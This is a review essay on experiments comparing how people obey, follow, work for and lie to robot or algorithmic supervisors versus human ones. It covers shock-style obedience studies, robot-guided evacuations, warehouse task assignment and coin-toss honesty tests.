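| Volunteer at a children's home | 324 | 0.72 | 0.42, or 0.62 for a more human-like AI |

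In the first of the six experiments on good advice, about environmental volunteering, the gap between 0.67 and 0.34 was barely significant, with a p-value of 0.047. When Xu and colleagues adjusted for covariates (other characteristics that might affect the outcome, here gender, age, and familiarity with and knowledge of AI), the p-value rose to 0.067, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They had assigned people to supervisors at random, so the adjustment should not change much, and the small shift mainly confirms that the original result was borderline.

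The adherence ratio makes small experiments less reliable because it becomes extreme when someone's first choice is close to the recommendation. For example, if a participant plans to volunteer for 406 hours, is told that the algorithm recommends 416, and cuts her plan to 306, she has moved 100 hours away from a recommendation that was only 10 hours from her first choice, so her score is −10. One such person would lower the average of the 87 people in the AI group by about 0.12, more than a third of the gap. Scores in that group were almost three times as spread out as in the human group, so a few extreme values probably affected the result. The ratio is undefined for people whose first choice equals the recommendation, and Xu and colleagues had to exclude four of them. In the salary experiments, the researchers limited the problem by pulling extreme scores towards the rest.

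The walking experiment's result also weakened after adjustment, with the p-value rising from 0.018 to 0.050. Here, though, the covariates included how reasonable people found the advice, which they rated after hearing it. If people ignore an algorithm because its advice seems less reasonable to them, adjusting for reasonableness removes part of the effect being studied.

The later experiments support the overall finding more convincingly than the earlier ones. The gap favoured the human by 0.30 to 0.37 standard deviations in the volunteering experiment, the walking experiment and two of the donation experiments.

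Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to evaluation apprehension, since people worry less about being judged by an algorithm than by a manager. In the earthquake experiment, they told half of the participants that the supervisor would include the donation in a personal evaluation report, and the other half that it would not. People followed the human further than the algorithm when the donation counted towards their evaluation, but there was no significant difference when it did not. Counting the donation raised average adherence from 0.26 to 0.61, a larger effect than that of having a human supervisor rather than an algorithm. Evaluation apprehension is probably only part of the explanation, as Xu and colleagues estimate that it accounted for only about a tenth of the gap in the experiment on the team member in need, and about two fifths in the one on the child's operation.

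They also found that designing a machine so that people attribute human qualities to it (anthropomorphism) can narrow the gap. An AI that introduced itself in the first person as "Archie" achieved 0.62 in the children's home experiment, compared with 0.42 for one described in the third person as "Algorithm CyBer". This conflicts with the salary experiments, in which a human name and voice made no difference. A friendly manner may help an AI that asks people to volunteer for children but not one that asks them to discriminate against a parent. Testing this would require the same AI to make both kinds of request.

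People followed an algorithm's charitable advice less readily than a manager's, which suggests that conscience alone does not explain why participants in the salary experiments resisted CompNet. It seems more likely that an AI supervisor has somewhat less influence than a human one, whether it asks for something right or wrong. The salary researchers mention, but decline to recommend, replacing human supervisors with AI so that fewer employees carry out unethical orders. Doing so might also lead employees to pay less attention to ethical orders.

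### Why the shock experiment showed no gap

The shock experiment in which a robot matched a professor was too small to detect most of the online gaps, so its result does not necessarily contradict them. A typical gap is about 0.3 standard deviations. If people's readiness to obey follows a bell curve and 90% obey the human, a gap of that size means that 84% obey the machine. In a group of 20, that is 17 people instead of 18. An experiment would need nearly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

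Small samples can explain why the shock experiment disagrees with the online ones, but probably not why it disagrees with the radar experiments on dull work. In the radar experiments, the human coach's advantage was at least 1.4 standard deviations. On the same assumption, a gap that large would leave only 45% of people, or 9 out of 20, obeying the robot, and Grzyb and colleagues would very probably have noticed it.

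Part of the answer may be how long people had to keep obeying the robot. In the radar experiments, people stopped obeying the robots after about ten minutes. In the shock experiment, the few people who refused did so between the seventh and ninth buttons. Anyone who began to hesitate there had at most a few buttons left, and even a robot with limited authority might keep them going to the end.

A robot's physical presence is a less convincing explanation. The online AI supervisors were only names, messages and voices, while the shock experiment used a humanoid robot. But Jim sat in the same room as the Manitoba volunteers and still got much less obedience than the human did. Schneeberger and colleagues' virtual agent had no body, yet it got as much obedience as a woman did, although she was also on a screen.

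Milgram's students expected almost nobody to obey to the end, so what people say they would do in an imaginary office may be a poor guide to what they would do in a real one. The bonus experiment suggests that using imagined situations does not create the gap between humans and AI, since the gap persisted when the partner and the money seemed real. But even there, participants only had to type a number, and nobody urged those who disobeyed to reconsider. Disobeying a professor in person is harder, and disobeying a robot in person may be too.

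The laboratory's reputation may affect obedience more when people are told to give electric shocks than when they are told to do something tedious, such as renaming files. People who are about to hurt a stranger want some assurance that the procedure is safe, and the university provides it whether a professor or a robot gives the orders. No one needs that assurance to rename files, and participants can judge for themselves whether another hour of it is worthwhile. If this is right, participants in the shock experiment were relying on the university more than on the robot, and fewer people should obey the robot in a rented office with no visible link to a university.

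## Why people defer to a machine supervisor, and when they refuse

If people in a shock experiment obey more because of the university than because of whoever gives the orders, they should obey less often elsewhere. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) tested this without a robot in *Doubting the power of prestige*. They recruited participants online, held some sessions at a university and others elsewhere, and presented the research as either science or marketing. Neither the location nor the presentation significantly affected participants' behavior, and obedience stayed close to the levels Milgram observed.

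A university's reputation therefore probably matters less than one might think. People may still obey a robot because of the humans behind it, but there are several other explanations, and they predict refusal in different situations.

### Borrowed authority

People may obey a machine only because they accept the authority of whoever set it up. Participants know that a researcher or employer put the robot in the room, and they already accept instructions from that person. If they treat the robot's order as a message from its owner, a printed note should work about as well, and they should stop obeying once they think the owner doesn't want what the robot is demanding.

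Some of the Manitoba volunteers don't quite fit this account, because they suspected the robot was broken and carried on anyway. If it was broken, no researcher wanted them to continue. But they couldn't be sure, and they may have preferred renaming files for another half hour to the risk of spoiling somebody's research.

People seem to expect a human to be in charge. Shane Saunderson, a robotics researcher at the University of Toronto, once left a Pepper robot alone to receive participants while he watched through a camera. He recalls in Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* that participants came in, looked around for a person, and were mostly uncomfortable for 30 seconds to two minutes.

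The prestige study counts against only one version of borrowed authority. A marketing test also has somebody who recruits people, pays them and tells them what to do. A human experimenter may make up for a missing institution with his own authority. A robot might not be able to, so the setting could matter more when a robot gives the orders. Repeating the comparison with a robot would test this.

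Two researchers in Sydney tried to remove the experimenter's influence by testing passers-by instead of recruiting participants. On two Sunday afternoons, they put a PR2, a two-armed robot, in front of a main exit of a public building. It told anyone who approached that the exit was closed and that they should use another one 30 metres away. People had enough room to walk around the robot and press the button that opened the door. In the main version of the experiment, 29 of 48 people (60%) used the other exit.

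Nobody had introduced the robot to these people or vouched for it. But anyone who meets a guard at a door will probably assume that the building's management put it there, so people may still have been deferring to the management. The detour was also only 30 metres, and some people would have walked that far to avoid any large object in front of a door. The researchers did not compare the robot with a sign or a barrier alone, so the 60% does not measure the robot's own authority.

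Borrowed authority poorly explains why people comply when a machine contradicts its owner. In another experiment, the experimenter told 106 people to switch off a robot after working with it, and the robot then asked them not to. A third left it on. Those with more positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to leave it on, which suggests they acted out of sympathy rather than respect for authority. Some may also have guessed that the experimenter had planned the robot's request. A robot can therefore influence people against its owner's stated wishes, but this was a plea from a work partner, not an order from a supervisor.

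### Handing over responsibility or sharing a goal

Borrowed authority does not explain why people obey the researcher. Milgram proposed that people can act in one of two modes. In the autonomous mode, they direct their own behaviour. In what he called the agentic state, they carry out an authority's wishes and do not feel fully responsible for the result. They may be distressed by what they are doing and still feel unable to withdraw.

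The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher disagree. In their account, known as engaged followership, participants continue because they identify with science, see the experimenter as its representative, and believe in the project they are helping with. Haslam and Reicher expect participants who identify more with the learner to refuse.

One argument for this view comes from Milgram's prods. The first three were closer to requests or appeals to the needs of the experiment, and they generally worked. The fourth was a plain order that told participants they had no choice, and those who heard it refused. If people were merely instruments of the experimenter's will, the order should have worked best. Haslam, Reicher and a colleague also asked people to read descriptions of Milgram's conditions and estimate whom a participant would identify with. Obedience was higher in the conditions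 where these readers expected participants to identify more with the experimenter.

Grzyb and Dolinski defend the agentic state. They argue that a polite request from someone in authority can work as an order, as most employees know. The fourth prod may have failed because it was false, since the experimenter had promised participants they could leave. They also point to Milgram's fifth experiment, in which the raters expected participants to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter. On that basis, participants should have refused unusually often, but 62.5% obeyed to the end. If people obey for the sake of science, presenting the procedure as a marketing test should have reduced obedience, but it did not in the prestige study.

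The marketing result is the strongest of these objections, although people can also want to help a company that is paying them. The fifth experiment is a weaker objection, because a correlation across many conditions can hold even if one condition doesn't fit. Grzyb and Dolinski also argue that participants' stress and need for prods show that they were not willing followers, but people who believe in a project can still be horrified by what it requires of them, so this is weak evidence.

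The agentic state theory also has trouble explaining how participants assigned responsibility. After Milgram's sessions, they divided responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had obeyed fully assigned the experimenter only slightly more than they assigned themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that people may have blamed themselves only afterwards, when they had time to reflect. That is possible, but then the answers can't count as evidence for the agentic state either.

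One experiment tried to influence participants' sense of responsibility directly by having them teach the learner first. A teacher should feel partly to blame for a pupil's mistakes and so be less willing to punish them. This feeling of blame could explain why the teachers needed extra prods, but teaching someone also creates a bond with that person, so the teachers' reluctance fits engaged followership equally well.

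The agentic state theory implies that people will obey a robot only if they can hand over responsibility to somebody. If they think a machine cannot answer for an injury, they would hesitate more than with a professor, unless they hold the people who run the robot responsible. Engaged followership implies that the purpose of the work matters more. People would be more likely to obey a robot when they believe in the project and see the robot as part of it, and less likely when it simply gives orders.

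The existing robot experiments don't show which of the two accounts is right. Both are consistent with the equal obedience to robot and professor in the Polish shock experiment. In Manitoba, the purpose of the work was the same under both supervisors, yet far fewer people obeyed the robot. Engaged followership can explain this only with the added assumption that people don't see a robot as a member of the group doing the work. Saunderson suggested something similar about his Pepper experiment, telling Popular Science that authority depends partly on a shared identity, which people may struggle to feel with "a bag of wires and bolts".

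### Trust in competence

People might also follow a machine because they think it knows more than they do. This is deference rather than obedience, and it gives them a reason to refuse when the machine makes mistakes. Researchers came to doubt that people do refuse in such cases, largely because of one experiment.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each of 26 participants to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. The robot, now lit up as an emergency guide, directed people to an exit at the back, although they could also leave by a doorway with exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it perform badly minutes before.

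The researchers had not expected this, because in their earlier simulations most people refused to use a robot in an emergency if it had first taken them on a roundabout route. The physical experiment had 13 people, which is enough to rule out a refusal rate that high but not a much lower one. If 15% of people would refuse to follow a faulty robot, all 13 would still follow it in about one experiment in eight.

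Robinette and colleagues then tried more obvious failures with another 16 people. In some sessions, a member of the team apologised during the walk to the meeting room and told the participant that the robot was broken again. Of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit, according to R&D World (2016). Everyone in the main experiment had followed it, so the five who did not must have been among these 16. Only failures during the emergency itself deterred people. Even then, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, some participants headed for a dark room blocked by furniture.

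When the researchers asked people why they had followed the robot, most said either that it knew more than they did or that nobody would program a robot to lead people astray. The first reason is trust in the robot's competence, while the second is closer to borrowed authority because it depends on trusting the robot's makers. Although the robot had struggled to find a meeting room, a person could reasonably think that finding a fire exit was a separate and better tested function, especially on a machine labelled as an emergency guide.

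In an account of the experiment from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, where Robinette worked, the researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. They also suggest that participants may have realised there was no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment, in which case they were obeying the researchers. *The Development of Overtrust* adds that people in danger may be glad to let a robot take some of the responsibility for choosing a route.

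Later experiments had more mixed results. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports a virtual evacuation in which remote participants saw a robot that had or had not made a mistake on the way to a meeting room. Some also saw a crowd running in the other direction. The robot either led participants to the exit or directed them towards another robot further along. The table gives the percentage who followed.

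| What participants had seen | Robot led them to the exit | Robot directed them to the next robot |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd going the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

When the robot led the way, its mistake alone reduced following by 15 percentage points, and the crowd alone reduced it by 30. If these effects had added up, about 30% would still have followed after seeing both, but fewer than 12% did. A mistake therefore seems to matter most when people have somebody else to follow. Participants in the smoke-filled building were on their own, which may be one reason so few of them abandoned the robot.

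The table also suggests that a robot's competence may matter less than what it does at the time. Even after a mistake, a robot that walked ahead kept more than twice as many followers as a faultless robot that only pointed. Following a guide that is already moving requires less of a decision than setting off alone.

In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) tested 112 people in a physical building. A smoke alarm went off while participants were reading, and robots offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), the same team describe the 14 people assigned a single robot guide for the whole route. The robot had brought them to the reading room about four minutes earlier, and a hidden operator controlled it throughout.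 Twelve of the 14 followed it.

A preregistered replication in virtual reality, *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, found that people chose exits in much the same way as in the physical building. So there is good evidence that people will follow a working robot to an exit they don't know. These experiments did not repeat the test with a faulty robot, and the main physical evidence for that case still comes from those first 13 people. Wagner also acknowledges that his laboratory had mixed results when it tried to confirm its simulations in real buildings.

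People who are calm and have time to compare a machine's advice with their own judgement rely on it less when it makes mistakes. Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* describes a Drexel University experiment in which 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with a Pepper robot. The robot's errors reduced both their trust in it and their reliance on it. A worker whose software assigns an impossible route is usually closer to this situation than to a fire, but unlike the Drexel participants, the worker may have to follow the route anyway.

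### Social pressure

People may carry on with a task they know is pointless because they find it hard to refuse a supervisor face to face. Trust in the supervisor's competence doesn't explain this behavior. Milgram noticed that his participants dreaded seeming arrogant or rude if they stopped. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a supporting comparison across obedience conditions. An average of 11% of people completed the procedure when they could stop without confronting the experimenter, compared with 55% when they couldn't. The conditions also differed in other ways, so fear of confrontation may not explain the whole gap.

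Dolinski and Grzyb describe the participant as choosing between two people he does not want to hurt. He will offend or harm the experimenter if he stops and harm the learner if he continues. In their experiment with 160 people, participants obeyed more when the experimenter was physically present and less when the learner was. If the experimenter is a robot, the pressure to continue should be weaker, because most people don't think they can hurt a robot by leaving.

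Evaluation apprehension also implies that people should obey machines less. Refusing a manager is unpleasant partly because she may think badly of you, whereas a machine has no opinion of you to worry about. But this depends on who sees the refusal, since a program that reports every refusal to a manager could make people more anxious than a human supervisor who soon forgets it. As the earthquake experiment suggested, a human supervisor's advantage may depend on whether the advice counts towards an evaluation.

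A machine's perceived lack of mind could also make people obey it less than a human, because they may doubt that it understands what it is asking for or can foresee the consequences. If this is the main reason, the gap in obedience should remain even when nobody is evaluating the people receiving the orders, and it should shrink when the machine seems more thoughtful. The salary experiments give little support for the second prediction, since a human name and voice did not make people follow the AI further.

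Robots can still exert some social pressure. People are more willing to carry out an odd request, such as throwing a book in the bin, when the robot is physically present than when they see it on video. But Discover's *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure* reports an experiment in which children conformed to a group of robots and adults did not. This fits the idea that most adults don't care much what a robot thinks of them, though conforming to a group is different from obeying a supervisor.

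Making a machine more human-like could therefore increase obedience, because refusing it would feel ruder or because it would seem to understand more. People volunteered more for an AI called "Archie" than for an impersonal algorithm, which may be an example. But human likeness can backfire because people may then judge the machine as they would judge a person. In the Drexel experiment, Pepper's social gestures did not protect it from the effects of its errors. An exploratory analysis suggested that the gestures made those effects worse, because people reacted to the expressive robot's mistakes more as if somebody had let them down than as if a device had failed. This finding needs repeating, because exploratory results often don't hold up and all the participants were men.

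Human likeness may also cause problems when a robot is in charge. Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts* reports that participants in Saunderson's experiment described the authoritative Pepper as inhuman and creepy. Other participants met the same model of robot as a helper, so its appearance alone can't have been the problem.

### Resistance to control

Some people refuse an order because it is an order, a reaction psychologists call reactance. When they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose, they want to restore it, sometimes by doing the opposite of what they were told. They may accept such a threat from a manager whose position they recognise but resent it from a machine. If so, giving a robot more authority could reduce its influence.

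Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, found that the robot Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than as the experimenter. Their 32 participants did difficult memory and attention tasks. Each participant gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer, and the researchers measured how far the answer had moved towards the suggestion. For half of the participants, Pepper was the experimenter and no human was in the room. For the other half, Saunderson was the experimenter and introduced Pepper as a helper.

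Popular Science gives a figure of about 60% for the helper robot, with little difference between men and women. For the robot in charge, it gives about 25% among men and 45% among women. These figures are probably average shifts in people's answers, since the article also reports that most participants under the robot in charge changed their answers. Saunderson speculates that the men felt threatened by a robot with authority over them. But dividing 32 people by sex and by the robot's role leaves about eight in each group, so the difference between men and women is uncertain.

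The experimenter's endorsement of the helper robot could explain the main result just as well as resistance to a robot in charge does. Saunderson told participants that Pepper was there to help, which may have made them trust its suggestions more, but no human vouched for Pepper when it was in charge. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a third group in which a human introduced Pepper as the boss.

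Saunderson and Nejat also tested "real authority", their term for control over rewards and penalties. Every participant did the tasks once with Pepper offering money for correct answers and once with it taking money away for wrong ones. Pepper was more persuasive when it offered rewards. The researchers explain this with prospect theory, which holds that people tend to play safe to secure gains and take risks to avoid losses. If Pepper's suggestion seemed safer than their own guess, they would follow it for a reward but gamble on their own answer to avoid a penalty. However, according to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, the rewards came first. If everyone did the tasks in that order, people may have listened to Pepper less in the second round because they had become used to the tasks or tired of its suggestions.

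This was a test of persuasion rather than obedience, because participants were free to ignore Pepper and had no wish to quit. A robot boss could therefore be less convincing than a helper and still be better at keeping people working.

The robot guard in Sydney provides a more direct test of whether forceful behaviour provokes resistance. In a preliminary version, the robot held a sign saying the exit was closed and gave its instructions without moving its arms. In the main version, it had no sign, but it spread its arms and raised its torso when somebody kept walking towards it. People rated the moving robot as more aggressive (2.35 compared with 1.73 on a five-point scale), and fewer obeyed it, 60% compared with 78% (29 of 37) in the preliminary version.

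An 18-point drop in groups of this size is not statistically significant. It might also be due to the missing sign, since a written notice makes it more believable that an exit really is closed. In the main version, people who obeyed and people who didn't gave the robot similar ratings for aggression. The researchers concluded that trust was more likely than intimidation to explain obedience, partly because those who obeyed had a higher average score for how safe they felt (2.92 compared with 2.33). But the question, as printed in their paper, defines 5 as "extremely unsafe". If participants used the scale that way, the people who obeyed felt less safe, which would suggest that fear played a part.

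In *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?* (Hou, Lee and Jung, 2023), each participant made decisions with one human and one robot. The researchers made the human the leader, the robot the leader, or neither. The leader influenced participants more, whether it was the human or the robot. Participants generally liked the human better, but they considered the leader more competent.

This does not necessarily contradict the Toronto result. Hou and colleagues put the robot in a group with a human and gave one of them a recognised position, whereas the authoritative Pepper was alone in a room where people expected to find a researcher. A position of authority may help a robot influence people only once others accept that position. This kind of legitimacy would also explain why Wagner recommends that evacuation robots should "be authoritative", with beacon lights and forceful gestures,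 while Saunderson recommends the opposite for robots that give everyday help. People expect somebody to take charge in a fire, but not during a memory puzzle. Wagner's advice is a design principle, and he does not report an experiment comparing a commanding robot with a polite one.

### An experiment to separate borrowed authority from the machine's own

Most of the evidence comes from cases where the robot's owner either supports the order or has said nothing about it, so people can assume that obeying the robot will please the owner. An experiment could remove this assumption by having the owner withdraw support while the robot keeps giving orders.

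Suppose an agency hires people to rename files in a rented office for a flat fee, which they keep no matter when they leave. A third of them have a robot supervisor, a third have a human, and a third see only text on a screen. All three supervisors use the same prods to keep people working. Before leaving the building, a manager tells half of each group that the supervisor speaks for her and that she wants them to follow its instructions. She tells the other half that she already has enough files, that they can stop whenever they like, and that nobody will check when they left. She adds that the supervisor will keep telling them to continue because nobody has changed its instructions or, if the supervisor is human, because he has not yet heard about the change.

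If a robot's authority comes only from the manager, people should obey it no more than the text on the screen once she withdraws her support. Any remaining advantage over the text would be the robot's own influence. Suppose that 60% of people stay to the end with the robot when the manager supports it, but without her support 25% stay with the robot and 20% with the text. Her backing would then account for 35 percentage points and the robot itself for only 5. If 50% stayed with the robot without her support, the robot itself would account for 30 points. The human supervisor provides a comparison, since people may feel awkward about walking out on him even when they know the work is useless.

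Curiosity could still explain part of the robot's influence, so everyone in that group should spend time with it before the work starts. The researchers would also have to ask afterwards whether people believed the manager, because someone who suspects a test of diligence will keep working for her sake. With about 140 people in each of the six groups, or 840 in all, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 35% and 20%. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between 25% and 20%, it would need about 1,100 people in each group.

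## How hard and how honestly people work under a machine supervisor

A worker can obey a machine supervisor and still do very little, as the 37% fall in files renamed under the Polish robot suggests. How much he does depends partly on what he gains and loses by slacking off.

### A simple model of shirking

Suppose a worker gains g from shirking, for instance an hour's rest. The supervisor notices with probability p, and the worker then loses F, perhaps a bonus. Shirking also causes some discomfort, d, which includes guilt, awkwardness and evaluation apprehension. A worker who weighs only these things keeps working if

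p·F + d ≥ g.

In this example with invented numbers, a worker gains 10 from shirking and loses 40 if caught. A human supervisor detects 15% of shirking, and disobeying her causes him 5 in discomfort. His expected penalty plus discomfort is 0.15 × 40 + 5 = 11, which is more than he gains, so he works. Software detects 20%, but disobeying it causes only 1 in discomfort. The total falls to 0.20 × 40 + 1 = 9, so he shirks even though detection is more likely. He would work under the software only if it detected at least 22.5% of shirking.

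With a penalty of 40, the employer must raise the chance of detection by 2.5 percentage points to make up for each point of discomfort lost. If the software can't detect a lapse, only discomfort deters the employee. Suppose an employee could save herself 3 by not helping a new colleague, and nobody records who helps whom. She helps under the human supervisor, because her discomfort at not helping would be 5, but not under the software, where it would be less than 3.

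The model treats g, the gain from avoiding work, as fixed, but a supervisor can change it. People who think the work is shared fairly may find it less of a burden and so gain less from avoiding it. Workers also have to guess p, the chance of being caught, so their beliefs about the software can matter more than its accuracy.

### Effort under a watching robot and an assigning algorithm

A robot's presence can improve people's performance even when it has no power to punish them. Houser's *Having a 'mean' robot as your boss might improve your performance* describes a 2018 experiment by Spatola and colleagues, in which 58 young adults did the Stroop task. They had to name the colour of printed letters while ignoring the word itself, such as "green" printed in red. Everyone first did the task alone, then repeated it either alone or with a humanoid robot at the edge of their vision. The robot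 had chatted with them beforehand, and had been friendly to some and contemptuous to others, even making negative comments about their intelligence. The friendly and contemptuous robots made the same movements during the task.

Performance improved notably under the contemptuous robot but not under the friendly one. The improvement was about as large as in earlier experiments with human supervisors, but this experiment had no human supervisor for comparison. The groups were also small, with about 19 people in each if they were equal in size.

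The robot gave no orders and imposed no penalties, so fear of being caught can't explain the improvement. The researchers suggest that an unpleasant robot makes people more alert. That might happen near anything hostile, even if people don't care what it thinks of them, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about the discomfort of disobeying. Alertness also helps more with naming colours than with renaming files for 80 minutes, where the main problem is boredom.

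Evidence from a real workplace is more favourable to machines. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) studied warehouse workers who collect goods from pick lists. Workers were 15.56% to 17.86% more efficient when they received their lists from an algorithm rather than a person, according to McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*. They also thought the algorithm's assignment was fairer. The effect lasted beyond the first day, so novelty alone doesn't explain it. The researchers replicated the main results with other warehouse workers.

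People worked more productively when the process was "seemingly driven by an algorithm", the researchers say in a passage quoted by UCLA Anderson Review. They attribute the difference to how the assignment was framed, so the algorithm did not have to produce better lists to have this effect. According to Olin Blog, the gain was larger among more educated workers and those who cared more about how difficult their lists were. This fits the fairness explanation, because someone who minds getting a hard list has more reason to suspect a human of giving the easy ones to friends.

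In the shirking model, assigning work more fairly would lower g. If g fell from 10 to 8 in the earlier example, the worker under the software would keep working, because the left side would still be 9. The warehouse result is consistent with the Polish one because the robot in Poland replaced the supervisor, while the warehouse algorithm only assigned work. The warehouse workers presumably still had human managers whose opinion mattered to them.

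Automating the evaluation of work may be riskier than automating its assignment. In *The impact of process automation on performance*, Strobel (2025) put 508 online participants into pairs of one worker and one manager. Each worker received 120 points, worth $1.20, and decided how many to give up as "effort". The manager earned two points for each point the worker gave up. If the effort reached a threshold the manager chose, the experimenter paid the worker a 120-point bonus. In the manual version, the manager saw the worker's effort before choosing the threshold. In the automated version, the manager fixed the threshold in advance and could make no exceptions. Workers chose an effort level for each version.

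Workers gave up about 62 points on average in the manual version and 51 in the automated one, a drop of 17%. They expected the automated threshold to be about 11 points lower, which matches the drop in their effort, but managers set similar thresholds in both versions. Workers may therefore have been aiming for the bonus in both cases and misjudged what the automated rule required. Fairness doesn't seem to explain the drop, since 84% called the manual process fair and 81% the automated one.

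If so, an employer could probably recover much of the lost effort by announcing the threshold. But Strobel asked workers about their expectations only after they had chosen their effort, and did not reward accurate answers, so some of them may have been justifying a choice already made. Choosing more effort also meant only giving up points, which is less tiring than working. And because a human set the threshold, the experiment tests the kind of rigid rule that many workplace systems apply, rather than AI.

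How fair people consider a machine also seems to depend on what it does. Strobel reviews two studies of imagined situations, Lee (2018) and Newman and colleagues (2020), in which people considered an algorithm's performance review less fair than a manager's. In Lee's study, people considered the two equally fair at mechanical tasks. Allocating pick lists is fairly mechanical. Rating a person's work takes more judgement, and Newman and colleagues found that people worried that an algorithm would reduce it to numbers.

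### Lying to a machine that cannot catch anyone

To isolate the discomfort term, an experiment has to remove any chance of detection. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche did this with coin tosses in *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018, published in a journal in 2022). They asked students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times, usually at home, and paid them 2 Swiss francs for each toss they reported as successful. Some students reported to an experimenter in a voice call or written chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. Everyone reported in the same words and knew there would be no follow-up questions.

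The experimenters could not tell whether a particular student had lied, but an honest group should report success on about half of its tosses. Let m be the share of unsuccessful tosses that people report as successful, and assume that nobody reports a successful toss as unsuccessful. The reported success rate, s, is then 0.5 + 0.5m, so m = 2s − 1. A group that reports 62% success has misreported an estimated 24% of its unsuccessful tosses.

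| How students reported | Students | Unsuccessful tosses misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call with a person | 152 | 7.6% |
| Written chat with a person | 86 | 11.8% |
| Voice call with a machine | 69 | 20.2% |
| Online form | 161 | 23.4% |

Students lied about three times as often on the form as in a call with a person. The automated call produced nearly as much lying as the form, so the recorded human voice made little or no difference. The gap between the form and the call with a person was almost the same when the researchers repeated the comparison a year later with new students. In the combined results, students misreported an estimated 9% of unsuccessful tosses to people and 22% to machines. The University of Michigan School of Information gives these figures as the proportion of participants who cheated, but the proportion who lied at least once could be quite different.

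Reporting to a person rather than a machine mainly discouraged implausible lies. If all students were honest, they would report eight or more successes 5.5% of the time. Students reporting to a person did so 8.4% of the time, and those reporting to a machine 20.9%. Reports of six or seven successes, which are easier to believe, were about equally common with people and machines. This pattern suggests worry about being judged more than guilt, because guilt should also deter a lie that nobody would suspect. In a separate survey, people who imagined taking part said they would care much less about the impression they made on the automated system than on a person.

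Under the shirking model, students who could not be caught would report a failed toss honestly only if lying about it caused them at least 2 francs' worth of discomfort. Even on the form, they reported most failed tosses honestly. An honest student would earn 10 francs on average, while students actually averaged about 10.7 francs in the voice call and 12.3 on the form. Replacing the person with a form therefore cost about 1.6 francs per student, probably less than the wages of somebody to answer the calls. An employer might reasonably accept some extra dishonesty in return for such savings, although the calculation changes when a false report could hurt someone.

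Automated reporting may also attract dishonest people. In a second experiment, Maréchal and colleagues had 380 new participants report one round of tosses under identical conditions, then choose whether to report another round by call or by form. About half chose each. For every additional success people claimed in the first round, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form. The true link with dishonesty is probably stronger, because some people who claimed many successes were just lucky. If a company lets employees report their hours to either a manager or an app, the app's records might be less accurate partly because dishonest employees are more likely to choose it.

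In a later experiment by Biener and Waeber (2024), people were similarly more honest with a human than with a chatbot. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) reviews that study and cites experiments in which people cheated less beside a robot or digital avatar than when alone, provided that it showed awareness of what was happening, even if it could not intervene. The robot and avatar results don't conflict with the coin tosses, because they compare a machine with nobody rather than with a person. Lying in front of a machine seems to cause some discomfort, but less than lying to a human.

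### When the machine can check and punish

At work, a false report usually carries some risk. Protte and Mir Djawadi added this risk in an experiment with 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany. Each student drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number on a computer. One student per session won €15 times the number they reported. Unknown to the students, 95 of the 100 cards were twos. One student drew a one and reported it honestly, and everybody else drew a two, so anyone who reported a number above two was lying.

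The winner then faced an audit, in which either the experimenter drew numbered balls or a computer program applied the same odds. The auditor looked at the card with probability r/10, where r is the reported number. If the actual number, a, was lower, the chance of punishment was then (r − a)/r. The overall chance of punishment was therefore (r − a)/10, so each extra step of exaggeration added 10 percentage points of risk.

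A student with a two could honestly claim €30. Reporting a six gave a 60% chance of €90 and a 40% chance of €15, for an average of €60, the highest of any report. But each session had about 17 students and only one winner, so the €30 advantage was worth less than €2 on average when a student typed the number. Mild discomfort could outweigh that, and some students may have been honest because they disliked the risk.

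In six of the ten sessions, students read the rules of the audit beforehand. In the other four, they read only that a human or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the prize.

| Auditor | Rules | Honest | Exaggerated, but not to six | Reported a six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Known | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Machine | Known | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| Human | Hidden | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
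| Machine | Hidden | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

When students knew the rules, they were about as honest with the machine as with the human. This may differ from the coin-toss results because everyone in Paderborn typed their number into a computer. The human auditor would get involved only later, and only with the winner, so nobody had to lie directly to a person. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate difference. The 95% interval for the gap in honesty runs about 21 percentage points in either direction.

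The difference was much clearer under hidden rules, where students were more than twice as likely to report a six when the auditor was a machine. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one experiment in fifty. The published test gives slightly weaker evidence, since it compares the size of the lies among only the 39 students who lied under hidden rules. The proportion of liars did not differ significantly among the four groups. So there is better evidence that a machine auditor with hidden rules encourages bigger lies than that it makes more people lie.

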